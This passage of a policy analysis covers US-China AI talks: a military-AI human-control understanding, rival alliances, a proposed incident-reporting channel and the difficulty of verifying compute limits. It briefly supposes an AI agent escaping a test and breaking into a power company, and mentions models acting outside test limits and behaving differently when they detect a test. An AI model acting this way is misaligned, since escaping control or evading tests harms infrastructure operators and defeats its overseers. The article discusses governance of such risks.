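The only text the leaders issued together that day was a declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. It has four points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). None concerns AI. The section on nuclear war does not repeat the 2024 promise, though it would have been an obvious place to do so.

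If Bessent's narrower version is right, the understanding requires little change from the American military, whose existing policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. It would matter more if commanders later wanted to hand over larger decisions to AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both sides define which decisions people must make. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and may be "involved" without exercising much judgment.

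### Trump's speech and the rival clubs

In a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with some bad elements, and said "we have to be careful", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

He could oppose global rules and still want a deal with Xi, but the speech conflicts with how China wants to make rules. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the bilateral talks but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

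Each country is also gathering partners. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China, has 26 signatories. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 members. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but notes that Pax Silica is non-binding and that Kazakhstan has joined both. Neither group includes both the United States and China, so the two governments are more likely to agree on a safeguard in their bilateral talks.

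### Since the summit

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place.

Military contacts have continued. The two countries' defence officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the Trump administration have slowed the talks, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports.

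Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. China's ambassador to South Korea called Xi's attendance "highly likely", according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). Decisions on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce also appear to be on hold until then, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, so AI may get little time.

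### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Without a warning, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might assume that the government had ordered it. A working channel would let the Americans explain what had happened and help to stop the agent:

1. The developer reports the escape to an American agency, ideally within hours.
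2. Technical staff at the agency decide whether it is serious enough to tell China.
3. They send their Chinese counterparts the time of the attack, the systems affected and signs that identify the agent.
4. The Chinese staff block the agent and report what else they find.

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has fully taken this first step. China's cybersecurity reporting rule would cover a break-in but not every loss of control over a model. California has a reporting rule for large developers, but the federal government does not, so Washington may not hear about an incident it should warn Beijing about.

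The second step needs a threshold for sending a notice. Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The choice greatly affects the workload. A British organisation, CLTR, recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, according to Huxiu. A notice for each would mean about ten a day, and officials might soon stop reading them. But if only serious harm triggers a notice, the warning could come too late to prevent any.

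Wang, in Huxiu, is more concerned about who decides what counts as a serious threat. If each government decides for itself, it can keep its own embarrassing incidents quiet while demanding to hear about the other's. Agreeing in advance on which incidents must be reported, such as any unauthorised access to a hospital or power grid in the other country, would make this harder.

The channel also needs staff to answer messages. Triolo thinks the technical staff could work within existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The American centre that tests frontier models could do the job, but its Chinese counterpart mainly represents the country in discussions abroad and may lack the authority. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds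 Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Protecting sensitive information is harder, because the most useful details are often the most dangerous to share. If the agent got in through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw would help the Chinese power company repair its systems, but it would also give the Chinese government a way into every other system with the same flaw. The Americans could instead send only the affected addresses and times, which would help contain the attack without explaining how it worked. Chan recommends starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). That would not help in an emergency, but it would let the staff get to know each other before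 an emergency happens.

A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim notices anything and the victim can check the technical details.

Even a well-designed channel can fail for political reasons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. An AI channel may have a better chance because both countries have something to gain from it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside American models that have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, so China, too, could one day have to explain an accident.

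### Why limits on development are harder to verify

A government loses little if its rival sends it a false incident report, but it could lose its lead if it agrees to limit AI development and the rival cheats. It would therefore want proof that the rival was complying with the limits, and that proof is hard to get.

Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, and today they can find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Training a model and answering customers' questions use the same chips, power and cooling.

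Biden's AI order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 12,500 of them could reach the threshold in less than eight months:

10^26 ÷ (12,500 × 4 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days

A data centre that size would fit within the 25-megawatt limits that Ohio towns approved in November. Hundreds of ordinary-looking buildings could hold one.

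A fixed limit on training compute would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run one-ninth the size could produce the same ability after two years. The governments would have to keep renegotiating the limit, or instead limit abilities, which they can measure only by testing the model.

Inspectors could examine computer logs, but this would reveal commercial and military secrets to them. Chips could record their own activity, but each country would have to trust the other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. American proposals to track exported chips probably did not reassure the regulator.

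Inspections have to be more reliable when governments have more to gain from cheating. Suppose a government gains 10 if it secretly breaks a limit and gets away with it, and loses 5 if the other side finds out. It can expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is above two-thirds. If it gains 40 instead of 10, the chance of detection has to be above eight-ninths to deter it. An agreement between governments that expect AI to bring lasting dominance would therefore need much stricter inspections than one between governments that expect a modest commercial gain.

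Limits are still possible. The largest data centres use around a gigawatt of power, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. A rule covering only the largest training runs would be much easier to check than a general pause, because anyone breaking it would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips. Employees might also report violations, though this would be riskier in China.

At the Brookings event covered by China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and data is lacking. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. The understanding on military AI would also be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor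 compliance. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval.

### Agreements that cost little

The talks can be read as a sign that rivals can share safeguards while they compete. Chinese officials joined the September session even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation that month. Xi met Trump three days after the new chip rule, which Beijing had threatened to answer with countermeasures. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings event that the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. He suggested that experts compare ways to test for loss of control and to handle models that behave differently when they detect a test. That could make both countries' models safer without either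 country having to promise restraint.

The other interpretation is that the governments have agreed only where they had to give up almost nothing. A government can warn the other about an escaped agent without losing any of its lead. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States "must stay ahead". According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had ruled out discussing chip controls in September. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks that summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

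Chinese distrust makes larger agreements harder. When an American proposal combines slower development with tighter chip controls, as Amodei's did, Chinese commentators can reasonably see safety as another means of containment. Wang's worry about one-sided definitions is a milder form of this suspicion. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but the chip rule probably influences Beijing more than his assurance does.

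The two readings are compatible because they concern different safeguards. The talks are decent evidence that the governments can agree on safeguards that don't affect which country leads, but almost no evidence about whether they can agree on ones that would slow either country down. Abiri proposed a harder test in the Chinese business publication Caixin on November 24. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could delay companies in both countries, so American officials could no longer object that only American companies would bear the burden.
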